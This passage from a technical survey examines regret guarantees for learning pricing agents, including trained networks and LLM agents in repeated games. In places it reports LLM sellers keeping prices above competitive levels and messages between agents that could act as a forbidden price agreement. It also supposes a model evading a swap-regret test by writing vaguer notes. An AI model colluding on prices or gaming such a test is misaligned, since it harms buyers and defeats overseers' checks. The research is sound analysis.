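The loss can occur with three equally strong bidders as well. Suppose three bidders value an item at 1 and a fourth values it at 0.5. The three all make the same random bid $X$, where

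$$\Pr(X \le x) = \frac{e^{-3}}{1-x}\quad\text{for } x \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1-e^{-3},$$

and each wins a third of the auctions in which $X$ is positive. The fourth always bids 0 and wins the tie when all four bids are 0, which happens 5% of the time. Each strong bidder earns $e^{-3}$ on average, or about 0.05, and no fixed bid would earn more, since a bid of $x$ would earn at most $(1-x)\cdot e^{-3}/(1-x)$. The fourth cannot gain from a fixed bid either. But in one auction out of twenty, the item goes to somebody who values it half as much as the others do.

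Gradient steps on the probabilities of bids rule this out. Ahunbay and Bichler prove that when at least three bidders share the highest value, every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least two of those bidders bid their full value or one grid step less. The seller then receives almost the full value, and the welfare loss disappears. This helps explain why gradient methods reliably found Nash equilibria in earlier auction simulations. Low external regret cannot explain it, and neither can the theorems about mean-based algorithms, because projected gradient ascent is not mean-based. Cai and colleagues add that the bidders need not use the same step size.

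### Networks that are trained and then deployed

The gradient steps that train a network change its weights, and the price is usually a complicated function of those weights. Profit is then not concave in the weights, so the proof can no longer use the slope of profit to bound the gain from a deviation. Training can stop at weights that no small change improves, even though a different price would earn far more. The deviations also differ, because a rule such as "charge 1.60 wherever the price was 1.78" may not correspond to any simple change in the weights.

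Developers often train agents to maximize the sum of rewards over many future rounds, and even perfect training on this objective can leave external regret. Against a rival that punishes price cuts, the network that does best on this objective keeps its price high and has external regret in every round, like the Q-learning sellers at 1.78. Better optimization therefore makes high prices and regret more likely.

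The regret bounds also apply only to the rounds in which the agent updates. Suppose a network has trained against sellers that charge 1.47, has learned to charge 1.47 whatever happens, and no longer updates. Against a rival that always charges 1.92, it earns about 0.366 a round, while a price of 1.66 would earn 0.410. A gradient learner would raise its price, but this network keeps earning 0.044 less than it could in every round. Buyers benefit from the lower price in this example, but a network that trained against high-priced partners could keep charging a high price when a lower one would earn more.

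The language models that Fish and colleagues tested had been trained with gradient methods, yet they set prices well above the competitive level.

### Calibration from minimizing a loss

Training does seem to provide one of the stronger properties, calibration, at least in a limited form. Networks that make forecasts usually train on a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to pretrain language models are both examples. A low loss does not by itself imply calibration, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that forecasts are close to smoothly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of the finished forecasts would reduce the loss by much.

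The argument is short for squared error. Let $v$ be the forecast and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The smooth calibration error $e$ is the largest average of $(y-v)\,h(v)$ over all functions $h$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than $v$ does. Take the $h$ that attains this maximum and change every forecast from $v$ to $v + e\,h(v)$. The average loss changes by

$$-2e\,\mathbb{E}[(y-v)\,h(v)] + e^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(v)^2] \le -2e^2 + e^2 = -e^2 .$$

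So if no adjustment of this kind could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A large network could represent such an adjustment with a small addition to its last layers, so thorough training plausibly leaves little to gain from one. This argument doesn't apply to a network that is later trained on rewards, because a reward for profit or for pleasing users is not a proper loss.

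This kind of calibration is also an average over a fixed population of cases. Suppose rivals in many small markets charge only High or Low, and a network forecasts a 40% chance of High in every market. In half of the markets rivals charge High 20% of the time, and in the other half 60%. The network is perfectly calibrated over the population, and sellers that follow its forecasts always charge Low. But in the markets where rivals charge High 60% of the time, Low earns 5.4 a round and Medium would earn 5.8. Sellers there have an external regret of 0.4 a round, which never shrinks if the forecasts stay the same.

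The algorithms that guarantee calibration against an adapting opponent avoid this by tracking their errors and randomizing their forecasts. A network with fixed weights and a predictable output does neither, so a rival with a copy of it can defeat it, as it could any deterministic forecaster. More training data from the original population would not help. To correct its forecasts after deployment, the network would have to adapt to the record of past rounds without changing its weights.

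## Whether in-context learners can be trained to the stronger criteria

An in-context learner is a model with frozen weights that adapts because its input contains the record of past rounds. The multiplicative weights algorithm adapts the same way, since its code is fixed and its choices differ between rounds only because the list of past payoffs grows. An in-context learner's regret is a property of its whole map from histories to actions, because a single reply has no regret on its own.

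Language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. Suppose one attention layer adds up what each price in the small market would have earned so far, multiplies each total by 0.5, and makes each price's probability proportional to the exponential of the result.

| Rival's prices so far | Totals for Low, Medium, High | Probabilities of Low, Medium, High |
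|---|---|---|
| High | 7, 9, 8 | 18.6%, 50.6%, 30.7% |
| High, Medium | 13, 14, 10 | 34.8%, 57.4%, 7.8% |
| High, Medium, Low | 16, 15, 10 | 60.4%, 36.6%, 3.0% |

The network's weights are the same in every row, yet it has moved from Medium to Low. It is running the multiplicative weights algorithm, so with a suitable multiplier it has the same guarantee. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models behave like this without special training.

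### The regret of language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models. In each round, the prompt listed the loss each action would have incurred in every earlier round and asked for the probability of choosing each action next. It did not mention regret or explain how to use the history. The researchers checked whether regret per round kept falling, and estimated the power of $t$, the number of rounds, with which total regret grew. A power below 1 suggests that regret per round is going to zero.

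GPT-4 passed on most sequences with random losses or smooth trends. It also had low regret in six standard two-player games and in 100 random games with three or four players, often lower than that of follow-the-regularized-leader. Results were weaker in longer runs. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, with only each action's total loss in the prompt, GPT-4o's regret grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for follow-the-regularized-leader.

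GPT-4 failed most clearly when the losses depended on its own choices. In each round it assigned probabilities to two actions, and the action with the higher probability then incurred a loss of 10, while the other incurred none. An agent that gives its preferred action a probability of 80% loses 8 a round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5, so the agent's external regret is at least 3 a round. To avoid this, an agent has to keep both probabilities close to 50%. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to time, either in this test or in one where the lower-loss action alternated and the losses were noisy.

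Park, Liu and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the successes. If the training text contains noisy observations of some options, followed by the option that is truly best, a model that learns to predict the ending has to guess the best option with the right amount of uncertainty. With Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to running follow-the-perturbed-leader. A formula based on this idea predicted GPT-4's behaviour well where its regret was low, but not where it failed. GPT-4's ability to keep regret low therefore seems to depend on the situation, and it kept prices high in the market studied by Fish and colleagues.

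### The form of the history

How a prompt presents past rounds can affect an LLM agent's behavior as much as what happened in them. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o act as drivers for 40 rounds. In one game they had three routes, and the one across a bridge always left a driver at least 30 points better off than either alternative, whatever the others did. The table gives the average number of drivers who took the bridge route. "Regret" here is how much better off a driver would have been in that round by taking the best route.

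| Information about each past round | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In equilibrium all 18 take the bridge. Human subjects averaged 14.8, and multiplicative weights 13.9. With full transcripts and payoffs, most of the GPT-4o drivers kept choosing routes that were worse in every round, so they failed even the test for dominated actions. Telling them their regret largely fixed this, but somebody has to calculate that regret, which in a market requires knowing demand. (The drivers did not benefit. They pay 360 each when all take the bridge, and would pay 300 if they split evenly between the other two routes.)

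In a second game without the bridge, each route averaged almost exactly nine drivers with full transcripts, as in equilibrium. But the majority kept shifting from one route to the other, and in a typical round only about 15% of drivers were on the emptier route, compared with about 40% with summaries.

Summaries can also leave out too much. Goodyear and colleagues' summaries listed every round and omitted only the model's earlier replies. When Park, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the total loss for each action, its regret rose sharply on a sequence whose pattern it had recognized from the full history. These totals are enough to run multiplicative weights, but Blum and Mansour's construction uses one learner per action and needs separate totals for each learner, so three actions require nine numbers.

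### Newer models

More capable models have not removed the problem. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) measured regret in auctions where models set prices. At GPT-5.4's default setting, 72% of its regret came from auctions it lost. With more thinking, regret from lost auctions fell by a factor of 4.9, but regret from pricing too low rose from \$3,054 to \$5,058. Total regret fell from about \$10,900 to about \$6,700. Newer models were not always better. At default settings, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.100 on the benchmark, compared with 0.295 for Opus 4.6.

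Models also fail to act on their own reasoning and forecasts. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma2 27B on problems where an agent sees only the payoff of the action it takes. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases the model then took the action that looked best so far. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini forecast its opponent's action. The best reply to the model's own forecast would have earned more than its actual choice in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three. The higher rate with three actions is a problem for the stronger criteria, because vanishing swap regret is stricter than vanishing external regret only when there are at least three actions. These results also mean that calibrated forecasts would not be enough without a separate step that chooses the best reply.

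*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that off-the-shelf reasoning models can learn their opponents' strategies from earlier rounds and come to play best replies, so that their play eventually matches a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The paper tests this on Qwen 3.5-27B in five games. Even if the argument is right, it offers buyers no protection, because the equilibria of a repeated pricing game include high prices backed by the threat of a price war. The paper also predicts that agents that plan ahead will sustain equilibria that short-sighted agents cannot.

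### Training on regret

A more direct approach is to make regret the training objective, as Park, Liu and colleagues do with what they call regret loss. Ideally, this loss would be the network's regret on the worst possible sequence of payoffs, but finding that sequence after every weight update is too hard. They instead sample several sequences and count those with higher regret more heavily. The training needs no examples of correct actions. Because the payoffs are drawn in advance, the network never faces a rival that punishes price cuts, so it has no chance to learn that keeping prices high is profitable.

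Small transformers trained in this way had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 had not, although GPT-4 still did better in random games. Park, Liu and colleagues proved that a one-layer network that chooses a point in a ball implements follow-the-regularized-leader when its weights are the best possible.

Language models are harder to train like this because they produce their decisions as text, one sampled token at a time, and regret provides no direct gradient for each token. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. The model plays the same scenario several times, and the researchers calculate the regret of each run and train the model on its lowest-regret runs, including the reasoning it wrote. They repeat this process several times. The table shows average total external regret when the model has three actions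 and learns afterwards what each would have earned.

| Model and payoffs | Before | After | Follow-the-regularized-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b, sine trend | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, sine trend | 11.2 | 9.8 | 11.3 |

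The Gemma runs lasted 50 rounds and the GPT-4o mini runs 25, both longer than the runs used in training. Training lowered regret, but unevenly, and the evidence was weaker when the models saw only the payoff of the action they took. In that setting, tests comparing final regret before and after training gave p-values of 0.28 for Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B and 0.089 for GPT-4o mini, so chance could explain the differences.

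Other methods use existing algorithms to train models. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a poker solver to calculate the regret for each possible move and turns it into a reward for every decision. *EVOLvE* (2024) trains language models to imitate the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which learns well in a fixed environment. That algorithm would be a poor choice for pricing, because it was the only one with which two sellers kept prices high in tests by Bichler and colleagues.

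### A network for swap regret

All of these methods target external regret or reward. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extend regret loss to swap regret. They start with external regret and a one-layer attention network that outputs a probability for each action:

$$\pi_t = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{s<t}\big[\,V u^s (a\cdot u^s) + (V + v\,a^{\top})\,u^s + v\,\big]\Big).$$

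The vector $u^s$ lists what each action would have earned in round $s$. The matrix $V$ and the vectors $a$ and $v$ are the trainable weights, and softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of its inputs. The training loss is the average squared regret over $T$ rounds, with every payoff drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

They prove that this loss has a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which $V$ is a multiple $\eta$ of the identity matrix, $a$ is zero and all entries of $v$ are equal. The network then computes

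$$\pi_t = \text{softmax}\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} u^s\Big).$$

This is smoothed fictitious play, also called multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate $\eta$. Here $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, as the regret guarantee requires.

The proof covers each group of weights. Changing all entries of $v$ equally has no effect, because adding the same number to every action's logit doesn't change the softmax output. By symmetry between the actions, the gradient for $a$ is zero and the gradient for $V$ depends only on $\eta$. The loss falls as $\eta$ increases from very small values and rises again once $\eta$ is somewhat larger, so its slope is zero at some point in between.

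A network can learn from payoffs that are pure noise because the loss squares the regret, which penalizes variation as well as a high average. Every strategy has the same average regret on such data, since past payoffs do not help to predict future ones, but some strategies have steadier regret than others. A network that leans towards the leading action tends to earn more in the runs where the best fixed action does unusually well, which makes its regret steadier. If it leans too far, its own earnings vary too much.

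For swap regret, Park and Ozdaglar give the network one attention head for each action. Each head outputs a row of probabilities, like the learners in Blum and Mansour's construction, and the rows form a matrix $A$. As in that construction, a final layer finds the distribution $x$ that satisfies $xA=x$, here by repeated multiplication. The head for action $a$ should learn from the payoffs multiplied by $x_a$. Swap regret equals the sum of the heads' external regrets on these scaled payoffs, and the new loss is the average square of that sum.

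This loss has a stationary point at which each head uses only its own inputs and runs smoothed fictitious play. The whole network then computes exactly what Blum and Mansour's algorithm would. If every player used such a network, with a learning rate suited to the number of rounds, play would approach the set of correlated equilibria.

The protection against swaps in this theorem comes from a final layer that the researchers designed, not from training. Training produces several external-regret learners side by side. It uses independent Gaussian numbers in place of the scaled payoffs, so the final layer plays no part in the loss.

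### Twenty rounds of rock–paper–scissors

Park and Ozdaglar tested the trained network in a version of rock–paper–scissors where wins are worth different amounts. In equilibrium, players choose the three moves with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Against an opponent that plays all three equally often, two of the moves earn 0.111 a round on average and the third loses 0.222. A player that also chooses uniformly makes the losing move a third of the time, and would gain 0.333 on average each time by switching to one of the other two, so its internal regret is 0.111 a round. Replacing either of the other moves wouldn't help, so its swap regret is also 0.111.

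The researchers trained the network from random starting weights, then had copies play each other for 20 rounds. Before play, they had to multiply the heads' learning rates by three, the number of actions. Each head had received full-sized payoffs in training, but in play its payoffs are multiplied by a probability that averages one third, so without the adjustment it would react too slowly.

| Both players use | Internal regret per round | Swap regret per round |
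|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.1111 | 0.1111 |
| Trained network without rescaling | 0.0968 | 0.1627 |
| Trained network with rescaling | 0.0627 | 0.0956 |
| Blum and Mansour's algorithm | 0.0617 | – |

The first column shows the correlated-equilibrium gap, which Park and Ozdaglar emphasize, and there the network almost matches the classical algorithm. The second column shows swap regret, the quantity in the training loss, which is only 14% lower than under uniform play and is 46% higher without the rescaling. The result therefore depends heavily on the rescaling, although the rescaling follows from the number of actions and was not tuned on this game.

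Using rock–paper–scissors also limits what the test can show, because in a zero-sum game low external regret already leads to equilibrium on average. A pricing game with a collusive coarse correlated equilibrium would be more informative, because the choice between external and swap regret could change what buyers pay.

### From the small network to a deployed model

The experiments were much simpler than training a commercial language model would be. They used three actions and 20 rounds, and after every round the network received what each action would have earned, whereas a seller usually sees only the profit from the price it chose. With 15 prices, the network would need 15 heads and 225 input numbers per round.

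Training also may not end up at a given stationary point. Park and Ozdaglar prove that their stationary point for external regret is a local minimum only if $\eta$ alone is allowed to vary. Their experiments are more encouraging. In three runs from random starting weights, the one-layer network came so close to smoothed fictitious play that moving 2.7% of the probability would have made the two identical. But even this mismatch matters for a long-run guarantee, because if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it can increase regret by as much as 0.027 in every round, and this amount does not shrink over time. The learning rate does not shrink either, so a rate that suits the number of rounds in training is too high for a much longer deployment.

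Ordinary transformers also lack the layer that solves $xA=x$. Park and Ozdaglar trained networks with two and four standard layers, but on external regret. On sequences in which one action was better on average, the two-layer network had a total regret of about 4.4 after 20 rounds and the four-layer network about 4.3, compared with 7.0 for uniform play. It is unknown whether a standard language model could learn to solve the equation from swap-regret training. A developer who wants the guarantee today would do better to have the language model call a program that runs Blum and Mansour's algorithm, then charge the price the program returns.

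Swap regret can also guide the training of other neural agents. In *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a second network estimates what an agent would have gained from each alternative action. An added mechanism steers agents towards correlated equilibria that are efficient for the players, which in a market could mean high prices.

### What counts as an action

All of these results assume a fixed list of actions, but a language model produces text, so somebody has to decide which parts of the text count as actions. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) points out that training adjusts sequences of tokens, whereas planning requires choosing between actions in the problem.

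Researchers derive action probabilities from a language model's output in different ways. Park, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write out a list of probabilities. Some smaller models could not produce valid lists, so the researchers used the probabilities of the action tokens at the point where the answer appears. By then the model has already written its reasoning, which may have determined the choice, so these probabilities can make the model look more predictable than it is. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) always takes the most probable action token. That makes the agent deterministic, and no deterministic agent has low regret against every opponent. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures regret over stretches of text within a single answer, which is unrelated to how a model behaves towards its rivals.

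The exact definition of an action matters little for external regret as long as the alternatives are fixed prices, but it can determine whether a learner has swap regret. Suppose a seller in the small market charges Medium for ten rounds, while its rival charges High in five of them and Low in the other five. Before each round, the seller writes a note that correctly predicts the rival's price. The seller earns 50 in total, and always charging Low would also have earned 50. If only the price counts as the action, the seller has no swap regret. If the note counts too, the seller could have earned 10 more by replacing Medium with Low whenever it predicted a Low price.

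Counting the whole text makes the test too strict. If no two notes are identical, every action occurs only once, and swap regret compares the seller's earnings with those from the best reply in each round. Against a rival that chooses between High and Low by tossing a coin, the best replies earn an average of 6 a round, while no price chosen in advance averages more than 5. Every seller would then have a swap regret of at least 1 a round, however well it learned. A workable definition has to sort the notes into a limited number of groups, for example by the price predicted in them. But a model that knew about the test could get around this by writing vaguer notes.

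A regret calculation based on a game's actions also leaves out any messages the agents exchange before playing, even if those messages change how they play. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) let small language models send each other one sentence before playing repeated games with two actions each. The share of rounds in which they changed their action fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Between competing sellers, such messages could be the agreement that competition law forbids.

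## What each criterion costs in rounds and computation

Regret guarantees describe long-run performance, but a pricing program has to compete from its first day. We can therefore compare the criteria by the number of rounds an algorithm needs to guarantee an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever its opponents do. Below, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of actions, and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.05.

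In the standard logit market, a seller whose rival charges no more than 1.92 can earn at most 0.41 a round, so 0.05 on this scale is a profit of about 0.02. The Q-learning sellers, who charge 1.78, each give up 0.032 in profit a round, so a limit of 0.05 would rule them out but a limit of 0.1 would not.

### Fifteen prices and a million actions

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, use the standard bound for multiplicative weights, a total external regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Average regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after

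$$T = \frac{4\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Swap regret multiplies the number of rounds needed by a factor of $N$. This can be explained by treating every swap rule as an action in a larger problem, where the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. There are $N^N$ swap rules, and $\ln N^N = N\ln N$. Running multiplicative weights over all the rules would be impractical, since there are about $4\times10^{17}$ of them for 15 prices, but Blum and Mansour's construction needs no more rounds and only $N$ learners.

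The bound derived earlier for that construction, $N$ times the largest regret of any learner, is too pessimistic because the learners share the payoffs. Suppose they all use the learning rate $\eta$. The payoffs of the learner for action $a$ are multiplied by $x_a^t$, the probability of playing $a$ in round $t$, so its regret is at most $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta\sum_t x_a^t$. The probabilities add up to 1 in each round, and the sum over all learners is

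$$\frac{N\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T = 2\sqrt{TN\ln N} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{T}}.$$

| Actions | Rounds for an external regret of 0.05 | Rounds for a swap regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,600 | 13,000 |
| 15 | 4,300 | 65,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 22 billion |

For a seller that has 15 prices and changes its price every 15 minutes, the guarantee takes 45 days for external regret and 22 months for swap regret. With a million actions, it takes eight months for external regret and 630,000 years for swap regret. These guarantees hold against the worst possible opponent, and ordinary markets are usually easier. A seller could save time by using fewer prices, but a coarse grid can leave the sellers at a higher price, as the grid from 1 to 5 did.

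Keeping internal regret low appears to take far fewer rounds and much less computation, but only because a fixed tolerance for it means little when there are many actions. A program that chooses uniformly at random among $N$ actions plays each one in $1/N$ of the rounds on average, so replacing a single action cannot gain more than $1/N$ per round in expectation. With 20 prices, random pricing already meets a tolerance of 0.05. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) make the same point about very large games in *The Hidden Game Problem*. A standard with a fixed tolerance should therefore use swap regret, even though the two measures are equivalent in the limit.

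### Learners that run at different speeds

In 2023 two groups independently found a way to avoid the factor of $N$. Peng and Rubinstein were one of them. The other group, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, called its algorithm TreeSwap. Both algorithms average the recommendations of several external-regret learners that update at different speeds. A version with three learners could look like this:

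| Learner | Changes its probabilities every | Starts afresh every |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
| Medium | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| Fast | 1 round | 100 rounds |

Before each update, a learner receives the average payoffs since its previous update. In every round, the program averages the three learners' probabilities and draws its action from the result.

The proof relies on the fact that a swap rule has little to work with while a learner's probabilities stay fixed. Over such a stretch, no swap rule can earn more than the best single action. Let $B_0$ be the average payoff of the best single action for the whole history. Let $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ be the average payoffs if hindsight may choose a new best action every 10,000 rounds, every 100 rounds and every round. The slow learner has low external regret, so it earns at least about $B_0$, and swaps could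 raise this to at most $B_1$. For the medium learner, swaps could raise about $B_1$ to $B_2$, and for the fast one about $B_2$ to $B_3$. The program's average gain from swaps is therefore at most about

$$\tfrac13\big[(B_1-B_0)+(B_2-B_1)+(B_3-B_2)\big] = \tfrac13(B_3-B_0) \le \tfrac13.$$

With $d$ learners that each make $M$ updates before restarting, swap regret after $M^d$ rounds is at most $1/d$ plus the external regret of one learner. The number of actions $N$ affects only the external regret, which is small once $M$ is a large enough multiple of $\log N$. To bring swap regret down to $\varepsilon$, $(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds are enough.

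For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this is an exponential improvement in $N$, but the exponent makes the bound very large when $\varepsilon$ is small. The table uses the bound for multiplicative weights given above and the best choice of $d$. The 577 billion plans are those available to the seller with 15 prices and ten kinds of day.

| Permitted swap regret | Million actions, Blum–Mansour | Million actions, newer method | 577 billion plans, Blum–Mansour | 577 billion plans, newer method |
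|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $1.5\times10^{8}$ | $3.1\times10^{7}$ | $1.7\times10^{14}$ | $1.2\times10^{8}$ |
| 0.4 | $3.5\times10^{8}$ | $1.9\times10^{12}$ | $3.9\times10^{14}$ | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |
| 0.2 | $1.4\times10^{9}$ | $1.5\times10^{28}$ | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | $8.6\times10^{29}$ |
| 0.05 | $2.2\times10^{10}$ | $4\times10^{140}$ | $2.5\times10^{16}$ | $2\times10^{147}$ |

According to Dagan and colleagues, the newer method needs fewer rounds when $\varepsilon$ is well above $\log\log N/\log N$. That ratio is 0.19 for a million actions and 0.12 for the plans, but including the constants raises the thresholds to about 0.6 and 0.4. Setting $\varepsilon$ that high would let the Q-learning sellers stay at 1.78. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the newer method needs fewer rounds only if there are more than about $10^{167}$ actions, so this major theoretical advance doesn't help a seller with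 a price grid.

The newer bound also uses a slightly different measure of regret, calculated from the probabilities with which the program chooses its actions rather than the actions it happens to draw. Dagan and colleagues point out that if regret is calculated from the drawn actions, every algorithm needs at least the older bound of about $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. When there are more actions than rounds, many actions may be drawn only once, and the regret calculation can then replace each of them with whichever action did best in that round. An outsider who sees only posted prices can calculate only the more demanding version, based on drawn actions.

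### Why a learner must pay one price or the other

Both groups also proved lower bounds. A learner needs either $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number of rounds exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

The adversary that Dagan and colleagues construct keeps each action live for a limited time. Suppose there are 1,024 rounds. One action is live for all of them, two for half of them each, four for a quarter each, and so on down to actions that are live for a single round. In each round, 11 actions are live, and the adversary picks one of them to pay 1. All other actions pay 0. The longest-lived action has a 1/66 chance of being picked, the next has 2/66, and so on up to 11/66 for the shortest-lived.

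A learner that plays the longest-lived action during the first half would have earned 1/66 more per round by playing the action that is live only for that half. But if the learner keeps playing the longest-lived action in the second half, the same swap would lose in that half what it gained in the first. To prevent this, the adversary tosses a coin halfway through each action's life, and on heads a duplicate action takes over its payoffs. If the learner then switches to the duplicate, it has played the old action only in rounds where the swap was profitable, so it has regret. If it stays with the old action, it earns nothing and also has regret.

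Playing only the shortest-lived actions does not help either, because each occurs just once in the record and can be replaced in hindsight with the action that earned a reward.

This construction needs about four times as many actions as rounds. With fewer actions, the adversary repeats each stage for several rounds, and random differences between the twins force a regret of about $\sqrt{N/T}$ per round, the classical rate.

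Peng and Rubinstein's version of the bound is nearly exact. When there are far more actions than rounds, average swap regret cannot fall faster than $1/\log T$, up to a constant. To halve its regret, a learner must then square the number of rounds, whereas quadrupling it is enough under the classical rate.

### Memory, time and missing payoffs

Multiplicative weights stores and updates $N$ weights, one for each action. Blum and Mansour's construction needs $N^2$ weights and also has to find a stationary distribution in every round. With 15 prices that is 225 weights, which any computer can handle easily, but with a million actions it is $10^{12}$ weights, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes each, all of which change after every round.

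TreeSwap takes time proportional to $N$ per round on average, and memory proportional to $N/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best choice for a million actions is 23 learners, which hold 23 million weights in total. So the newer method needs little computation per round, but still far too many rounds to be practical.

A seller that observes only its own profit needs roughly $N$ times as many rounds as one that also knows what its other prices would have earned. For external regret, the number of rounds rises from order $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ to order $N\log N/\varepsilon^2$. For swap regret, the best result before TreeSwap was $N^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$. If the constants stayed the same, a seller with 15 prices would need 65,000 rounds for external regret and 975,000 for swap regret. At one price change every 15 minutes, 975,000 rounds would take 28 years. Dagan and colleagues adapted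 their method to this setting so that the number of rounds grows almost linearly with $N$, but again with an exponent of order $1/\varepsilon$. A seller can avoid the extra rounds by calculating what its other prices would have earned, if its model of demand is right.

Learning is faster when every player runs the same suitable algorithm. Peng and Rubinstein cite methods whose average swap regret then falls in proportion to $N/T$, up to logarithmic factors, so they need about $N/\varepsilon$ rounds instead of $N/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this reduces the number of rounds by a factor of about 20. But competitors who agree on an algorithm are already coordinating, and a seller can't count on the faster rate against a rival that uses a different one.

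### Action sets with structure

Large sets of actions usually have some structure. Each of the 577 billion plans, for example, consists of ten choices among the same 15 prices, and an algorithm may be able to use this.

Dagan and colleagues showed that players in games with several moves can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium over whole plans in polynomial time if the permitted error is fixed. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this does not extend to small errors. In some games, any learner needs a number of rounds exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a plan, to bring its average swap regret below a certain inverse power of $d$.

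The same paper shows that when players choose from general polytopes, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a central computer that knows all the payoffs. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium exists. One of the proofs uses a game in which each player chooses a point. Player 1 wants to be close to player 2's point, and player 2 wants to be close to $f(x)$, where $x$ is player 1's point and $f$ is a given function. A Nash equilibrium requires a point with $x = f(x)$, which is hard to find. A correlated equilibrium only requires a set of points, each of which is an average of values of $f$ on the set. The proof therefore uses several slowed-down copies of $f$ at once, which force some point in the set to lie close to a solution of $x = f(x)$. For ordinary games with several moves, it is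 still unknown how hard it is to compute a precise correlated equilibrium.

#### Linear swap regret

Learners can avoid this obstacle by allowing fewer deviations. Linear swap regret covers only deviations that are linear functions of the plan, plus a constant. These include "charge Low on Mondays wherever the plan was Medium" but not a rule that applies only when the plan combines a High price on Mondays with a Low price on Tuesdays.

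The response-based algorithm of Anagnostides and colleagues, which also minimizes profile swap regret, has a linear swap regret of order $d\sqrt T$. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The only earlier efficient method had a bound of order $d^4\sqrt T$. The seller with 15 prices and ten kinds of day has $d = 150$, so the number of rounds needed at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ drops from $10^{20}$ to 9 million, ignoring constants. However, the algorithm must first transform the set of plans into a well-rounded shape, which can take a lot of computation.

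#### A single number

A seller that sets one price can choose from an interval instead of a grid. If the loss is convex and changes no faster than the price, Hu and colleagues achieve swap regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$, down from about $T^{2/3}$ in earlier work.

A fixed grid cannot achieve this. When losses are predictable, the grid needs about $\sqrt T$ points to keep rounding errors small. When losses are noisy, an adversary can cause random error at every point, so the grid should have only a few points. Hu and colleagues therefore use several grids at once and choose a finer one in rounds where the loss is more predictable. The logarithm matters in practice, because even with a constant of 1, $\sqrt T\log T$ falls to 5% of $T$ only after about 46,000 rounds.

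This guarantee, unlike the one for gradient steps on a price, covers every swap rule, including those that treat neighbouring prices very differently. It still requires convexity, which the logit market lacks at high prices.

#### Combinations and irrelevant actions

Suppose a shop chooses 5 of its 100 products to promote each day, from about 75 million possible combinations, and learns only its total profit. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of learners at different speeds to such problems. Swap regret grows as $T\log(d\log T)/\log T$, where $d$ is the number of products, and in many applications the work per round is polynomial in $d$. For 100 products, the average regret is still 0.37 after a billion rounds, even with a constant of 1. The proof also assumes that payoffs are fixed in advance, so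 it does not cover rivals that react.

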